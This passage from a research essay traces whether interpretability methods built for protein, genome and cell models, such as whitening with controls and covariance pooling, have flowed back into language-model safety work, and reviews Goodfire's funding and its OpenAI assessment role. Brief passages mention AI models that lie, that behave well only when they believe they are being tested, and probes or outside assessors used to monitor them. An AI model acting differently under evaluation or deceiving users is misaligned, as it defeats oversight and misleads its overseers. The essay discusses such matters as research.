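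Goodfire's own comparison also suggests that a team without Pleiades could have analysed fragment length, methylation and cell type and found that fragment length performed best. The selection procedure used measures of all three and needed almost nothing from Pleiades. Pleiades did influence the size ranges that Goodfire used, but those ranges follow nucleosome lengths that biologists already knew.

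The SAE gave the researchers a reason to look at fragment length first, which fits Goodfire's claim that interpretability is a tool for "hypothesis triage". Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* explains that Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and had to decide which ones were worth its laboratory's time. The result is a lead that has passed one weak predictive test.

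Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger groups was underway, and in its account of the project for customers, it promises a publication on experimental validation. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running long-term studies with blood samples and brain tissue. No results from larger groups appear to have come out by December 2026.

In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared PrecivityAD2, a blood test that measures amyloid and tau proteins, for people aged 40 and over with cognitive symptoms (Thompson, 2026, *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40*). A test based on DNA fragments would have to work better than this one or add useful information to it. The Pleiades preprint reports better results from combining the network with protein markers, but the simple classifier has been compared only with other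 DNA measures.

Goodfire says its analysis gave Prima Mente insights for improving the design of Pleiades, the scientific model. Goodfire doesn't report changing the SAE because of what it learned about patients.

### Proteins designed by steering

Protein engineers could test more directly whether a feature controls the property it is labeled with. They would strengthen the feature while a network designs proteins, then make the proteins and measure that property. Several teams have done the design step.

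In *Steering Protein Language Models*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a technique from language-model research, editing protein models' activations to push them towards sequences with chosen properties. *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly steered the smallest ESM-2 model using its SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* either fixed the strength of features related to enzyme activity or removed them while the model generated sequences. Both changes raised the enzymes' predicted activity.

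The prediction came from another protein language model, which the team had fine-tuned on measurements of variants of α-amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch. Steering towards a high prediction can exploit the predictor's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true activity of 1.0, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest prediction will then be about 1.65, even though that design is no better than the others.

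*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) uses laboratory measurements of only a few variants of a protein (the "low-N" of the title) to learn which SAE features predict how well a variant works. Steering the predictive features produced the fittest variants in 83% of cases, compared with designing with ESM-2 alone. This figure is a comparison between two methods, so the share of designs that would work in a laboratory could be much lower if both often fail.

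There seem to be no published laboratory measurements of proteins, including antibodies, designed by steering SAE features. The SAE study of nanobodies found amino acids that nobody had previously linked to heat resistance. These are good candidates for an experiment, but the link still needs to be tested.

### The cost of a laboratory test

The basic reason for this gap, given in the Low-N study, is that tests of protein function are expensive and slow, so laboratories can usually characterise only a small number of variants. For each design, someone has to order the DNA, put it into cells, get the cells to produce the protein, purify the protein and measure what it does. A design can fail at any of these steps for reasons unrelated to the feature.

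Testing the SAE also takes many more proteins than finding a better enzyme, because an engineer can stop at the first success, while researchers testing the SAE need a second set of proteins designed without it for comparison. If 40% of ordinary designs and 60% of steered designs work, they would need to make and measure about 97 proteins of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A third set, steered with randomly chosen features, would show whether the particular feature mattered and bring the total to nearly 300.

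Checking predictions against old experiments is cheaper than running new ones. Laboratories have published the effects of many thousands of mutations, so researchers can check predictions about those mutations without making anything. *Improving Variant Effect Prediction by Steering Sparse Mechanistic Features*, a 2026 preprint, steers SAE features to make this kind of prediction. Kendiukhov likewise used an existing gene-silencing experiment to test Geneformer's circuits. But an old experiment covers only the changes someone chose to make at the time, and steering often produces a protein design that nobody has made.

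### What the outcomes changed

Most projects that come closest to a discovery have used outside evidence to judge a finding, without changing the interpretability tool.

| Work | Highest grade so far | What the outcome changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and butterfly photographs | Rediscovery | The choice of SAE design and layer |
| InterPLM's missing Swiss-Prot labels | Rediscovery, with support from a second database | No reported change |
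| Amino acids in heat-resistant nanobodies | Lead | No reported change |
| MatterGen's crystal candidates | Lead, with support from calculation | No reported change |
| Fragment length in Alzheimer's | Lead, with a weak test on 25 people | Ideas for redesigning Pleiades |
| EVEE's scores for disease variants | Confirmed prediction, using a probe | No reported change |
| Geneformer's links between genes | Lead that did badly against experimental data | The data for training new SAEs |

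Kendiukhov's work on Geneformer comes closest to laboratory feedback on an interpretability tool. The SAE features did badly against the gene-silencing data, which pointed to a possible fault in the SAEs. Kendiukhov tried to fix it by retraining them on cells from more tissues, but this barely helped.

The Low-N method also uses laboratory results, but only to choose which features to steer. To improve the SAE itself, a team would have to compare several SAE designs by how well their steered proteins worked. With 97 proteins for each of five designs, plus 97 unsteered ones, the team would have to measure 582 proteins, and even more to detect smaller differences between the designs. Language-model researchers can compare five SAEs on a benchmark without making anything, which is one reason they are likely to keep using benchmarks to choose designs, despite the flaws Chanin found in the benchmarks.

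## What has returned to the methods

Scientists have altered several of the tools they borrowed from language-model research, and they have built a few of their own. Language-model researchers could take these up as easily as biologists took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A method, check or finding is a return if it passes a test with three parts:

1. Origin: researchers first built it, or first showed that it works, in a scientific application of interpretability tools.
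2. Use: later work on language models or AI safety used it.
3. Path: a citation, shared code or a shared author connects the two.

The first part excludes ideas that language-model researchers took directly from a science, such as sparse coding, which came from the study of vision long before any biologist trained an SAE. The third part is there because people often have the same idea independently.

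Examples that pass the same test are easy to find in the opposite direction, from language models to biology. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda built BatchTopK for language models, and Migliorini and colleagues used it on the structure predictor Boltz-2 and cited it in their paper.

### Whitening with control cells

*Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser et al., 2025) studies vision networks trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists use such images to see how silencing a gene changes a cell, but the change may be much smaller than the ordinary variation between cells. An SAE trained to reconstruct the network's activations will use most of its features to represent the ordinary variation.

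The team dealt with this by rescaling the activations first, a step called whitening. They took the scale from control data, which normally means images of cells that nobody has perturbed. With $\mu$ for the average control activation, $v_i$ for the $i$-th principal component of the control activations and $\sigma_i$ for their standard deviation along it, the rescaled activation is

$$x'_i = \frac{v_i \cdot (x - \mu)}{\sigma_i}$$

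Suppose control cells have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and silencing a gene shifts cells by 1 along the second. Before whitening, the first direction has 400 times the variance of the second, so describing the second barely reduces the SAE's reconstruction error. After whitening, both have a standard deviation of 1 in control cells, and the gene's effect is a shift of 2. But whitening also magnifies noise in any direction that hardly varies.

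The second half of the method, Iterative Codebook Feature Learning, changes how the features are chosen ("codebook" is another word for dictionary). Iterative methods typically pick one direction, subtract what it explains, and look for the next direction in what remains. Suppose the activation is (4, 2) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0.96, −0.28) and (0, 1). An encoder that measures the activation along each direction gets 4, 3.28 and 2. TopK with $k$ = 2 then keeps the first two, which are near-duplicates. An iterative method picks the first, subtracts its contribution to leave (0, 2), and then picks the third, which makes the reconstruction exact.

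Using both halves together, Donhauser and colleagues recovered cell types and genetic perturbations from the network. The combination passes the first part of the test, though both halves are older. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field whitened their photographs before training, and picking directions one at a time is a standard signal processing technique called matching pursuit.

Language-model researchers now use matching pursuit in SAEs. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks includes it among five designs, and other work cites a 2025 paper on it by Valérie Costa and colleagues. If Costa's team drew on the microscopy study, then this half of the method returned to language-model research through them, but they didn't need to, because the technique was already in textbooks.

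The microscopy method's use of controls to define ordinary variation is its more original half, and it would suit safety research. A team could measure how a language model's activations vary over everyday conversations, use that variation to whiten the activations, and then look for what changes when the model lies. No language-model study appears to have borrowed this step.

### Putting the labels into training

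With an ordinary SAE, researchers train the features first and look for matching labels afterwards. ProtSAE, by Liu and colleagues, reserves some features for chosen concepts from the start and leaves the rest of the dictionary free. For each chosen concept, such as zinc binding, they train a linear classifier on annotated proteins to predict whether the concept applies. The reserved feature reads the activation along the classifier's direction. Training on reconstruction can change how strongly the feature responds, but not this direction.

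When Liu and colleagues tried this, the SAE tended to rebuild activations from the free features and neglect the reserved ones. They added a rule that if the classifier gives a concept a probability above 0.5, that concept's feature must be at least as strong as the average free feature. Suppose that average is 2 and the feature reserved for zinc binding has a strength of 0.5. The rule raises the feature to 2 if the classifier gives zinc binding a probability of 0.8, but leaves it at 0.5 if the probability is 0.3.

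They also used the logic of biological catalogues. Every protein with "NAD+ kinase activity" also has "catalytic activity", for instance. ProtSAE represents each concept as a ball in a space of many dimensions, and training pushes the ball for a narrow concept inside the ball for the broader one. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{annot}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{annot}} + \lambda_{\text{axiom}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{axiom}}$$

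where the second term penalises wrong predictions of the annotations and the third penalises violations of the logical rules.

A safety researcher might want a feature reserved for deception, since an ordinary SAE may not produce one. But the network may not use the direction that the classifier finds, which is also a problem with probes. There is also no catalogue of deception comparable to the Gene Ontology.

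ProtSAE passes the first part of the test, at least for the use of biological rules, but there is no sign that it passes the other two. Language-model researchers have had similar ideas without it. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues built dictionaries from labels for a well-studied language task in 2024, the year before ProtSAE. Mark Muchane and colleagues put hierarchies of meaning into an SAE's design in 2025.

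### Covariance pooling

Genome models produce a list of numbers for every DNA letter, but biologists often have just one label for a whole gene. They usually average the lists over the gene and train a probe on the result. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (Dooms, Wang and Pearce, 2026) points out that averaging loses information about which features occur together.

Their example is a protein that binds to RNA only where a certain motif sits inside an unpaired loop. Suppose there are four positions, and one number in each list detects the motif and another detects the loop.

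| Position | Sequence A (motif, loop) | Sequence B (motif, loop) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The protein can bind to A but not to B. The average is (0.25, 0.25) for both, so no probe trained on averages could tell them apart. Covariance pooling multiplies the numbers at each position with one another before averaging. If $X$ is the table of activations, with $T$ rows for the positions, the result is

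$$C = \frac{1}{T} X^\top X$$

For the two sequences this gives

$$C_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries off the diagonal are positive only for A, where the motif and the loop coincide.

With 4,096 numbers per position, as in the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, $C$ would have about 16.8 million entries. Dooms and colleagues therefore learn two matrices, $L$ and $R$, that first compress each list:

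$$M = \frac{1}{T}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

If $L$ and $R$ each compress 4,096 numbers to 32, $M$ has 1,024 entries. Researchers can train $L$ and $R$ together with the probe, or train them without labels to reconstruct $C$ as accurately as possible.

They compared covariance pooling with averaging in two small experiments on NTv3, another genome model. In the first, probes predicted 39 kinds of laboratory measurement along the genome, such as how accessible the DNA is. Covariance pooling raised $R^2$ by 52.9%, which would take a score of 0.30 to 0.46. In the second, it raised the AUC for predicting 763 Gene Ontology terms by 8.4%.

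Some of the gain may come from having more trained parameters rather than from co-occurrence. A good control would be to shift half of the compressed numbers along the gene before multiplying, which would break up the co-occurrences but leave every average unchanged. Averaging can also separate A from B if the network already has a direction for "motif inside a loop", since the average along that direction would be 0.25 for A and 0 for B. The order of the rows doesn't affect $C$, so covariance pooling can't detect that one feature comes ten letters before another unless the network has already encoded it.

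Second moments are an old statistical tool, but this way of pooling activations for probes passes the first part of the test. Goodfire later used it in EVEE, the probe on Evo 2 that scores disease variants. Both projects are in genomics, though, so the method still fails the second part.

Of the candidates, this method has the most obvious use in language models. A probe that monitors a chatbot also has to combine information from thousands of positions into one judgment. If one feature is active when the model is making a statement to the user, and another when it represents something as false, both may be active in an honest conversation about a myth, but at different positions, whereas in a lie they should coincide. Averaging each feature across positions can't distinguish these cases. Dooms and colleagues recommend the method for "other sequence-based modalities", which would include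 text, but they tested only DNA.

### SAEs for patterns that move

Many neural networks used in science work on fields, such as the speed of a fluid at every point on a grid. If an SAE has to rebuild a whole field, it needs a separate feature for every place where a pattern can occur. For example, the signals (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0) contain the same bump in different positions, but an ordinary SAE would use a different feature for each.

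Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, give each feature a map of where it occurs, in place of a single strength. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(\sum_c W_c \cdot \mathcal{F} z_c\Big)$$

where $z_c$ is the map for feature $c$, $W_c$ is its pattern, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which turns a signal into its frequencies. In effect, the decoder stamps the pattern wherever the map is active. One rule limits how many features can be active, and another limits how much of its map each can use. Because the SAE stores patterns as frequencies, it also works on finer grids than it saw in training.

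In one experiment, a handwritten digit moved across an image. As it moved, different features became active in an ordinary SAE. In the new SAE, the same features stayed active and their maps moved with the digit.

The design comes from neural operators, networks that researchers, including Anandkumar, developed largely to solve the equations of physics. But neural operators are a way to make predictions, not an interpretability tool first tried on a scientific model. Tolooshams and colleagues tested their SAE on digits and photographs, not on a language model or a physical simulator. The design moved from scientific computing to the study of images, so it fails the first two parts.

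### Scoring features against human labels

Scientists might be expected to have had the most influence on grading, because they have such good labels. Simon and Zou compared SAE features with curated annotations in 2024, and Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* applied their domain-level version of F1 to DNA. A similar method appeared in vision research in June 2026.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) scored the features of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, against people's labels for photographs. Simon and Zou had looked for the best single feature for each concept, but Klotz and colleagues looked for a small group because an SAE often splits one concept over several features.

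Their procedure first takes the best single feature and removes the images it accounts for. It then looks for the feature that best matches the remaining images, and stops when another addition no longer raises F1. Suppose images 1 to 4 show a striped belly, and three features are active on these images:

- P: 1, 2 and 3
- Q: 1 and 2
- R: 4 and 5

On their own, P, Q and R have F1 scores of 0.86, 0.67 and 0.33. Combining the best two, P and Q, still gives 0.86 because Q adds nothing to P. The procedure starts with P and then adds R, which is active on image 4, the only one left to cover. Together, P and R are active on images 1 to 5, for an F1 of 0.89.

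The procedure counts a group of features as active if any member is active. This would suit InterPLM's kinase features, which together might cover the whole binding site, but it doesn't help when a concept is a combination of features. For MolFormer's amides, a group that is active when either the C=O or the C–N feature is active would also pick out acids and amines.

Klotz and colleagues add two checks. They subtract the score that an untrained SAE of the same size would get, because a large dictionary matches more concepts by chance. They also make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a striped belly, and test whether the matched features switch on or off as they should. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to these edits, so the team recommends moderate sizes. This finding probably matters for protein researchers who pick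 large dictionaries for their match with Swiss-Prot.

This work resembles InterPLM, but the resemblance isn't evidence that it derives from InterPLM. It discusses earlier research on language and vision, and vision researchers had their own tradition of matching neurons to human labels, dating back at least to David Bau and colleagues in 2017. Even if it cited InterPLM, the method would have returned to the study of images, not of language models.

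### Following the citations

Three later papers on language models, each on a different subject, cite almost none of the interpretability work from biology, chemistry and materials science. If that work had shaped the methods, these papers should cite more of it.

None of the 32 references in Chanin's 2026 audit of SAE benchmarks comes from biology, chemistry or materials science, although the audit is about the problem that scientists' labels are supposed to solve. Chanin writes that SAEs with computable ground-truth quality are "only possible on synthetic models", and uses artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. On one standard benchmark, an SAE built from the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

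Chanin had a good reason to use artificial data. Biological labels describe proteins rather than the directions inside a network, so they couldn't have exposed that fault as clearly.

The second paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line of text. It found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line along a curve. Each SAE feature covers a stretch of the curve. Dictionaries of different sizes learned very similar features here, although other researchers had worried that larger ones would cut such curves into ever finer pieces.

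The paper's 79 references include work on place cells in the brain and on how people represent numbers, but no study of a protein, genome or cell model. Its authors thank two researchers at Goodfire for comments on a draft, which shows contact between the teams but not that any scientific method passed between them.

### Curved representations

The third paper has the best citation path of any candidate. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs wrongly treat each position in a text as unrelated to the positions before it. Using activations from up to 100 earlier positions, they could predict as much as 80% of the variance in a language model's activation at a given position.

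They designed an alternative that splits each activation into two parts at right angles:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}$$

An attention layer can predict the first part, $x_{p,t}$, from the earlier positions. The second part, $x_{n,t}$, is the new information, which an ordinary sparse encoder represents. On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in activations from Gemma-2-2B, the same as BatchTopK. But its predictable part followed the events in a story and separated the user's words from the assistant's in a conversation, while standard SAE features mostly grouped words by their form.

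The idea came from computational neuroscience, where researchers often separate slow, predictable signals from fast, surprising ones. So neuroscience changed a method for studying language models, but the change didn't come through any scientific application of SAEs. MotifAE, the protein SAE that encourages features to stay active across neighbouring positions, came out the same year with a related aim, but Lubana and colleagues don't cite it.

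Lubana and colleagues cite one study of a scientific model among their more than 100 references. In that study, from August 2025, Michael Pearce and colleagues at Goodfire, where Lubana also works, reported that Evo 2 represents species along a curved surface in its activations, and that distances along this surface follow the evolutionary tree. Lubana and colleagues list it with six other works as evidence that networks have curved representations.

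That passes the third part of the test and arguably the second, but it fails the first because language-model researchers already knew about such curves. Chris Olah and Josh Batson described a toy model of curved features in 2023, and Joshua Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week as a circle. The Evo 2 result made the pattern look more general, but research on language models would probably have followed the same course without it.

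Goodfire has since cited the tree of life in Evo 2 in *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026), which sets out a research agenda based on curved representations. Its other examples include the curve behind the proposed Alzheimer's biomarker and cases from language and vision. It is part of *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), which goes on to cover steering networks along such curves, with the aim of controlling AI systems.

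Safety researchers are interested in curves too. *Belief Manifolds and How to Steer Along Them* aims to use them to detect and change a language model's belief that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested would pass safety tests without being safe. But work on the project began shortly before Goodfire published on the subject, so this looks like another case of two groups having the same idea independently.

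### How strong is the case for a return?

None of the candidates passes all three parts.

| Candidate | Origin in a scientific application | Use in language models or AI safety | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening with control cells | Yes | None apparent | None apparent |
| ProtSAE's annotations and rules | Yes | None apparent | None apparent |
| Covariance pooling | Yes | None apparent, though reused in genomics | Shared company |
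| SAE neural operators | No, tested on images | None apparent | Shared architecture and author |
| Grading by human labels | Partly, with older roots in vision | Vision only | None apparent |
| Curved representations in Evo 2 | No, language examples came first | Yes, as supporting evidence | Citation and shared company |

The best argument that a return has nevertheless begun is that reference lists capture only part of how ideas spread. Goodfire's researchers work on genomes and language models in the same company. A researcher who has seen averaging destroy the signal in a gene's activations may well pool a conversation's activations differently, without citing the genomics work. The tools are also nearly identical, which makes them easy to reuse. Covariance pooling takes only a few lines of code, which would run on a language model's activations without changes.

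Stricter controls may spread in the same way. InterPLM's shuffled-network control was better than the controls in many language-model papers of 2024. But language researchers had their own reason to adopt such controls, because some had already drawn wrong conclusions from probes on random word vectors.

Hidden influence is also hard to distinguish from no influence, and the dates don't support it. Goodfire was publishing on SAEs for Llama 3 by September 2024, before its work on Evo 2. Its article on using features as rewards to reduce hallucinations in language models came out in February 2026, seven weeks before the probe-guided search for crystals.

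The most important recent corrections to SAEs came from work on language, images and artificial data rather than from biology, chemistry or materials science. They are Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, Chanin's audit, and Klotz's finding about large dictionaries. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds another that chemists in particular might need.

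Researchers tested whether a feature that is active on a sentence stays active when someone rewords the sentence without changing its meaning. Common features nearly always stayed active. For rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the result depended on $k$, the number of features that TopK keeps.

| | $k$ = 32 | $k$ = 64 | $k$ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features that survive rewording | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
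| Inputs with a near-tie at the cut-off | 10% | 27% | 54% |

A larger $k$ gave better reconstructions but made rare features less reliable, so a team that chose $k$ by reconstruction error would make this problem worse. The size of the dictionary made almost no difference. Rare features seem to become unreliable when many features have almost the same strength as the last one that TopK keeps, because a small change in wording can then push one out and let another in. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps the original features ranked above others of similar strength, and the survival of rare features rose by 8.8 percentage points.

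Chemists had run much the same test by rewriting SMILES strings. Their version is stricter, because two different SMILES strings can describe exactly the same molecule, whereas two sentences rarely mean exactly the same thing. But Huang and colleagues took their measure from earlier research on language models, and the related work they review covers language and vision.

Crowding at the cut-off could also explain some of the large effect that rewriting had on MolFormer, which Kenneth and colleagues attributed to features that track position. Their SAEs had 3,072 features and $k$ = 128, a combination that Huang and colleagues tested on GPT-2. The chemists could check this by retraining with $k$ = 32.

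Scientists' improvements to the methods have mostly stayed in the field where they arose. Researchers have applied InterPLM's methods to other protein models and Evo 2, and EVEE uses covariance pooling. One reason is that many of the improvements solve problems that don't arise in language models. For example, PairSAE handles Boltz-2's pair lists, and ProtSAE's rules need a catalogue that experts have spent decades building. That reason doesn't apply to covariance pooling or whitening with controls, which would make sense for language models too.

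### Whether it is too early to tell

InterPLM, the first of the main SAE studies in biology, appeared in November 2024. Most of the work that might contribute something back to language-model research was published in 2025 or 2026, so language-model researchers have had between a few months and two years to notice it.

Earlier borrowing between fields often took far longer. NLP researchers were applying sparse dictionaries to word vectors 19 years after Olshausen and Field's first paper on vision, and 19 years also passed between Pearl's 2001 work on direct and indirect effects and its use to study gender bias in GPT-2. An absence of returns in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none will come.

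But interpretability tools now spread between fields much faster than that. SAEs took a little over a year to get from Cunningham's work on language models to InterPLM. The Matryoshka design appeared on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2024, and Parsan and colleagues applied it to proteins the following year. If ideas travelled back at the same speed, something from InterPLM should have reached language-model research by early 2026. ProtSAE and covariance pooling are too recent for their absence from that research to be strong evidence that ideas aren't returning.

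How quickly methods spread also depends on who reads which literature. Biologists who want to understand a protein model have to read the language-model literature because the tools come from there, while language-model researchers can do good work without reading papers on proteins. A demonstration that covariance pooling detects lies that averaging misses would give them a reason to start.

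## People, money and motives moving between the fields

People, money and motives could come back from the sciences, as well as methods. A biologist might move into safety research, a hospital's contract might help fund that research, or a result about DNA might persuade investors to back interpretability in general. Citations don't record any of this, so the evidence has to come from author lists, job histories, funding announcements and interviews.

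### Researchers

The author list of *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* shows how closely the two groups have worked together. It includes Elana Simon, first author of InterPLM; Etowah Adams, first author of InterProt; Myra Deng, Liv Gorton, Daniel Balsam and others from Goodfire; and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Arc Institute says its scientists and those at the chipmaker NVIDIA brought in Goodfire and researchers from four universities.

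Goodfire developed techniques on language models and then applied them to Evo 2, so that project took language-model researchers into biology. There seems to be no clear example of someone moving the other way, from interpreting protein, genome or cell models to working on language models or safety. Two of InterProt's developers went on to work on a chemistry model instead.

Neuroscientists do enter the field. Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that many become interested in mechanistic interpretability. One Goodfire researcher finished a doctorate on models of memory in 2024, then moved from life science into safety research, taking up an alignment fellowship in June 2025 and co-writing a paper on decoding hidden reasoning in language models. Work on protein or genome models did not prompt that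 move. By November 2025 the researcher had returned to science and was working full time on scientific models.

Companies are also competing for interpretability researchers, who can now leave language models for jobs in biology. Radical Numerics, a biology company whose team created Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, advertised one such job in *Member of Technical Staff, Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

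### Goodfire's investors

Money is easiest to trace through Goodfire. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* described the company's 2025 funding round, which the investment firm Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Menlo's Deedy Das spoke of helping companies guide and control their AI systems. Neither mentioned biology, but the announcement also quoted Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc Institute, who said Goodfire's tools had extracted "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2.

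In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names B Capital as the lead investor. It doesn't name Anthropic, but its list of investors ends with "and others". By then science was a larger part of Goodfire's pitch. The company listed the Alzheimer's signal among its main achievements, next to a method that halved a language model's hallucinations, and called the signal the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

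Scientific results may therefore have helped to raise money that also pays for work on language models, which would be an indirect return. The announcements show that Goodfire thought the results worth advertising, but not that any investor would have declined without them. Any investor swayed by the Alzheimer's result was relying on a test on 25 people.

### Income from science

It is even less clear whether scientific customers pay for safety research. Goodfire's partners include Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic, Prima Mente and Radical AI, but the public announcements give no sums. For the Mayo project, Goodfire discloses only that Mayo has "a financial interest in the technology" and will spend any revenue on its non-profit mission. This suggests that Mayo might receive some money from the project, but it doesn't show whether Mayo pays Goodfire.

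The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, referred to seven-figure deals between Goodfire and large companies. Balsam didn't dispute this, but didn't say how many deals there were or whether the customers were in science. A seven-figure deal is worth less than $10 million, so Goodfire would need more than 20 of them to match the $200 million it raised in the two funding rounds. Unless it has signed a great many, investors have probably paid for more of its research than customers have.

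Even a large income from science wouldn't show whether the work leaves Goodfire with money for safety, because the projects also cost money. Suppose life-science partners pay $6 million a year. If their projects cost $4 million, Goodfire has $2 million left that it could spend on safety. If the projects cost $8 million, investors are covering a $2 million loss on biology, and some of them may have invested because of safety. The public record is consistent with either case.

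The two kinds of work also share tools, which makes it hard to divide the budget cleanly between them. Balsam says the vast majority of Goodfire's research effort goes into better ways of breaking models down into understandable parts. A hospital that paid for such a method would also be helping safety researchers, even if no money moved between projects. One service in Goodfire's *Life Sciences* checks whether a model's predictions depend on real biology or on artefacts in the data. This is particularly close to safety work, because safety researchers also want to know whether a model behaves well for the right reasons.

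Goodfire has one programme that clearly supports both fields. It offers grants, particularly to researchers in the life sciences and AI safety, for extended access to Silico, the company's platform of AI agents for studying and training models. Silico costs $1,000 a month, and Balsam says the company isn't making significant money at that price.

### The arrangement with OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards. The others, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, specialise in evaluating AI systems. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire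 will also publish findings.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks much like contract work. It could still make the models safer, but a contractor who reports to the developer gives the public less of an independent check than an auditor would.

The programme also fell short of its critics' expectations. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

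There is little sign that Goodfire's work in biology won it this role. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher whose evidence for readable neurons comes from image and language models.

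OpenAI reportedly considered paying at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Mowshowitz says Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable another way. The timing suggests that demand for safety work raised Goodfire's value more than scientific income did, although a price under discussion is not a valuation.

Scientific customers could also make an assessor less dependent on the AI companies it examines. An organisation that gets half its income from hospitals can more easily afford to lose a contract with OpenAI than one that gets all its income from AI developers. Goodfire's position is complicated, though, because one of its investors, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI.

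### Science as a reason to do interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues for interpretability mainly on safety grounds. If developers could see inside their models, they could look for deception and attempts to gain power, and might be able to block requests for help with weapons. Only a few sentences are about science. AI has become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but people often can't understand the patterns behind the predictions, and Amodei thinks interpretability can help. He also mentions a commercial motive: Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations for decisions.

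Goodfire describes scientific discovery as one of its two "pillars", alongside designing and controlling models. Balsam goes further and calls accelerating science the whole reason for building AI.

These motives are compatible but can favour different projects. A medical partner may be satisfied with a probe that predicts which DNA variants cause disease. A safety researcher needs to find behaviours that nobody has labelled, in a model that may be hiding them. Income from the medical work would support the safety work only if the company spent it that way or if both needed the same new tool.

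### Kendiukhov's case for moving to biology

Kendiukhov encourages interpretability researchers to switch to biological models, partly because safety research on language models could make them more capable. Kendiukhov extracted a working method for ordering blood cells from one biological model, scGPT, and warns that doing the same to a language model could have worse consequences. Researchers might find the circuit that a language model uses to plan several steps ahead and show that a much smaller version does nearly the same job. The developers of the next model could then build in the compact version from the start and use the freed capacity for something else.

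The scGPT result supports only part of this argument, because Kendiukhov did not use the extracted method to build a better or more efficient cell model. Balsam's examples are closer to the danger. He says Goodfire's staff have removed half the parameters from several robotics and biology models without losing performance. The Cognitive Revolution also lists outside users of Silico, including one who edited a model's weights to rescue a failed training run and a company that is trying to shrink the working memory language models use. Engineers can prune networks without interpretability, so we would need a comparison with ordinary pruning to tell how much it contributed. Still, people are using these tools to make models better and more efficient.

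The advice to switch is also hard to reconcile with Kendiukhov's other argument, that biological models are the best place to test interpretability tools. If those tests reveal which tools work, developers can use the tools to improve language models. If nothing carries over, the work avoids this harm but doesn't make language models safer either.

Moving to biology avoids some of the risk of publishing interpretability research. A cell model has no circuit for planning that a developer could copy, so studying one won't produce that kind of finding. But it could still produce better tools, which can carry over to other AI models and bring their own risk. No methods have come back from biology so far, which makes the move look safer, and also less useful to anyone whose main concern is AI safety.

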